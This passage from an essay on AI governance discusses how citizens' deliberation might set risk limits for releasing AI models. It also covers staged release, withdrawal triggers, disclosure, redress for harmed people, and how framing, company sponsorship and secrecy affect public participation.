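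In an experiment with a control group, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues also found that people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific uses (summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*). But deliberation doesn't always reassure people. The 77 citizens recruited for "GM Nation?" became more worried about GM crops.

Other evidence suggests that information can divide people. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, Americans with opposing worldviews disagreed far more after reading a balanced text. But they read it alone, whereas people in an assembly hear from those who disagree with them and can question experts. That might explain the different results, but the forecasters who debated AI extinction at length hardly changed their views.

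Deliberation can also change people's opinions without reducing disagreement. Suppose two of four people support a release, and after a discussion one supporter and one opponent swap sides. The vote is still two against two, but half the group has changed its mind. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that deliberation can rearrange opinions in ways that standard measures of polarisation may miss. Groups tended to move towards positions that speakers had supported, especially when the speakers gave good justifications, while new arguments had no such additional effect. The influence of good justifications is mildly encouraging, although a well-justified argument can still be wrong.

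None of these results shows that deliberation changes risk tolerance. People who accept a medical agent only if they can approve its actions are accepting a smaller risk, so their tolerance need not have changed. Someone who becomes more positive about AI may have discovered a use for it, which would bring Dev closer to Ana but leave Carla where she was. Researchers could test for a change in tolerance by asking participants, before and after deliberation, how many lives a model would have to save for each death it is expected to cause.

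### Oversight after release

The public can stay involved after a model's release, when evidence of actual harm replaces some of the forecasts. Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts on 27 safety measures. Reporting incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70 to 91 per cent of experts calling it effective. Reports should include near misses, like the stuck valve in Ohio that preceded the accident at Three Mile Island.

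A company can also release a model in stages, giving it to more users as monitoring increases confidence in its safety. If a model seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a release to 10,000 people would have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and a release to 300,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance. Staged release works for bad medical advice but much less well for terrorism, because early users are unlikely to include the rare person who wants to build a weapon. It also helps little once a developer lets people download the model.

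Regulators can decide in advance what would trigger a withdrawal, such as a certain number of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported using red lines to decide when to shut down a released system (1.07). But they were neutral (0.00) about automatically barring any model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. A trigger should therefore be based on something people can observe. Regulators should also set conditions for restoring the model, because a withdrawal can be temporary, as it was with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

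Regulators should publish their reasons for allowing or withdrawing a model, stating the estimated risk, the expected benefit and the tolerance separately. Ben could then challenge the estimate, and Carla could challenge the tolerance. Disclosure by companies matters too. Schuett and colleagues found moderate support for requiring companies to announce publicly when they exceed a threshold (0.81). Private-sector experts were less supportive than others of requiring companies to tell even an independent public body that a model had passed a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

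People harmed by an AI decision also need a way to challenge it. Colorado's 2026 bill lets people request human review of an adverse decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. The attorney general enforces the bill and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The bill creates no new right for individuals to sue. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that some people will be harmed and get no redress because no single body coordinates AI regulation.

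A review after a catastrophe would come too late to help the victims, so for catastrophic risks the right would have to let people or organisations challenge a release before it happened. Such challenges could expose a bad safety case, but they could also let a determined minority delay a useful model for years, as court challenges have held up Golden Rice. A short deadline for each challenge would limit the delay.

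### Speed, framing and secrecy

The public can help set limits on AI without judging each release. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes that an assembly decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose any incident, officials would respond within those bounds, and an assembly would later review what they did. An assembly might revise the limit every year or two, while a regulator applied it to dozens of models. This would address the objection that deliberation is too slow when developers replace models within months. Even so, a supporter of a worldwide citizens' assembly concedes in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that there may not be time for one.

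Using AI to speed up the process has drawbacks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 Germans about deliberation tasks that either people or AI would carry out. Respondents were less willing to join when AI would do the tasks, especially if they saw AI as risky. An AI-run assembly could therefore lose many of its most cautious members and recommend a looser limit. AI models can't replace the participants either. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* cites an investigation of 25 models, which found that their responses often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in an 88-country survey.

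The objection about framing is stronger, because whoever writes the questions can exclude some of the answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's moderators removed the statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because they could not act on it. That made sense for an exercise about testing models, but it meant participants could not vote for stopping. Meta's 2023 poll was about how chatbots should behave, and the six-company poll was about how people should use agents. Neither was designed to cover whether a company should release a dangerous model.

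Company sponsorship makes this worse. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 55 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. A body independent of both developers and campaigners could run the process, let supporters and opponents check the briefing, and always include the option of no release. It could also ask separate groups the same question in different but fair wordings. If one group set a limit of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, the wording would be affecting the result too much for a regulator to rely on either figure.

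Some evidence about AI, such as instructions for an attack, is too dangerous to show to a hundred members of the public, which makes public participation harder. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access to their systems similar to that of employees. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Landemore (2026) replies that such evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government if the labs engage them and set their risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help reassure them.

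An assembly can set a limit without seeing the secret evidence. Its members could say whether they would accept a release with a stated benefit if its chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Evaluators with access to the evidence would then estimate the chance, and the regulator would apply the assembly's limit. The public would still have to trust that estimate. A few assembly members with security clearance could check how the evaluators reached it, and the regulator could publish the evidence once it was no longer dangerous. Eve might accept that arrangement if the company had no say in choosing the evaluators.
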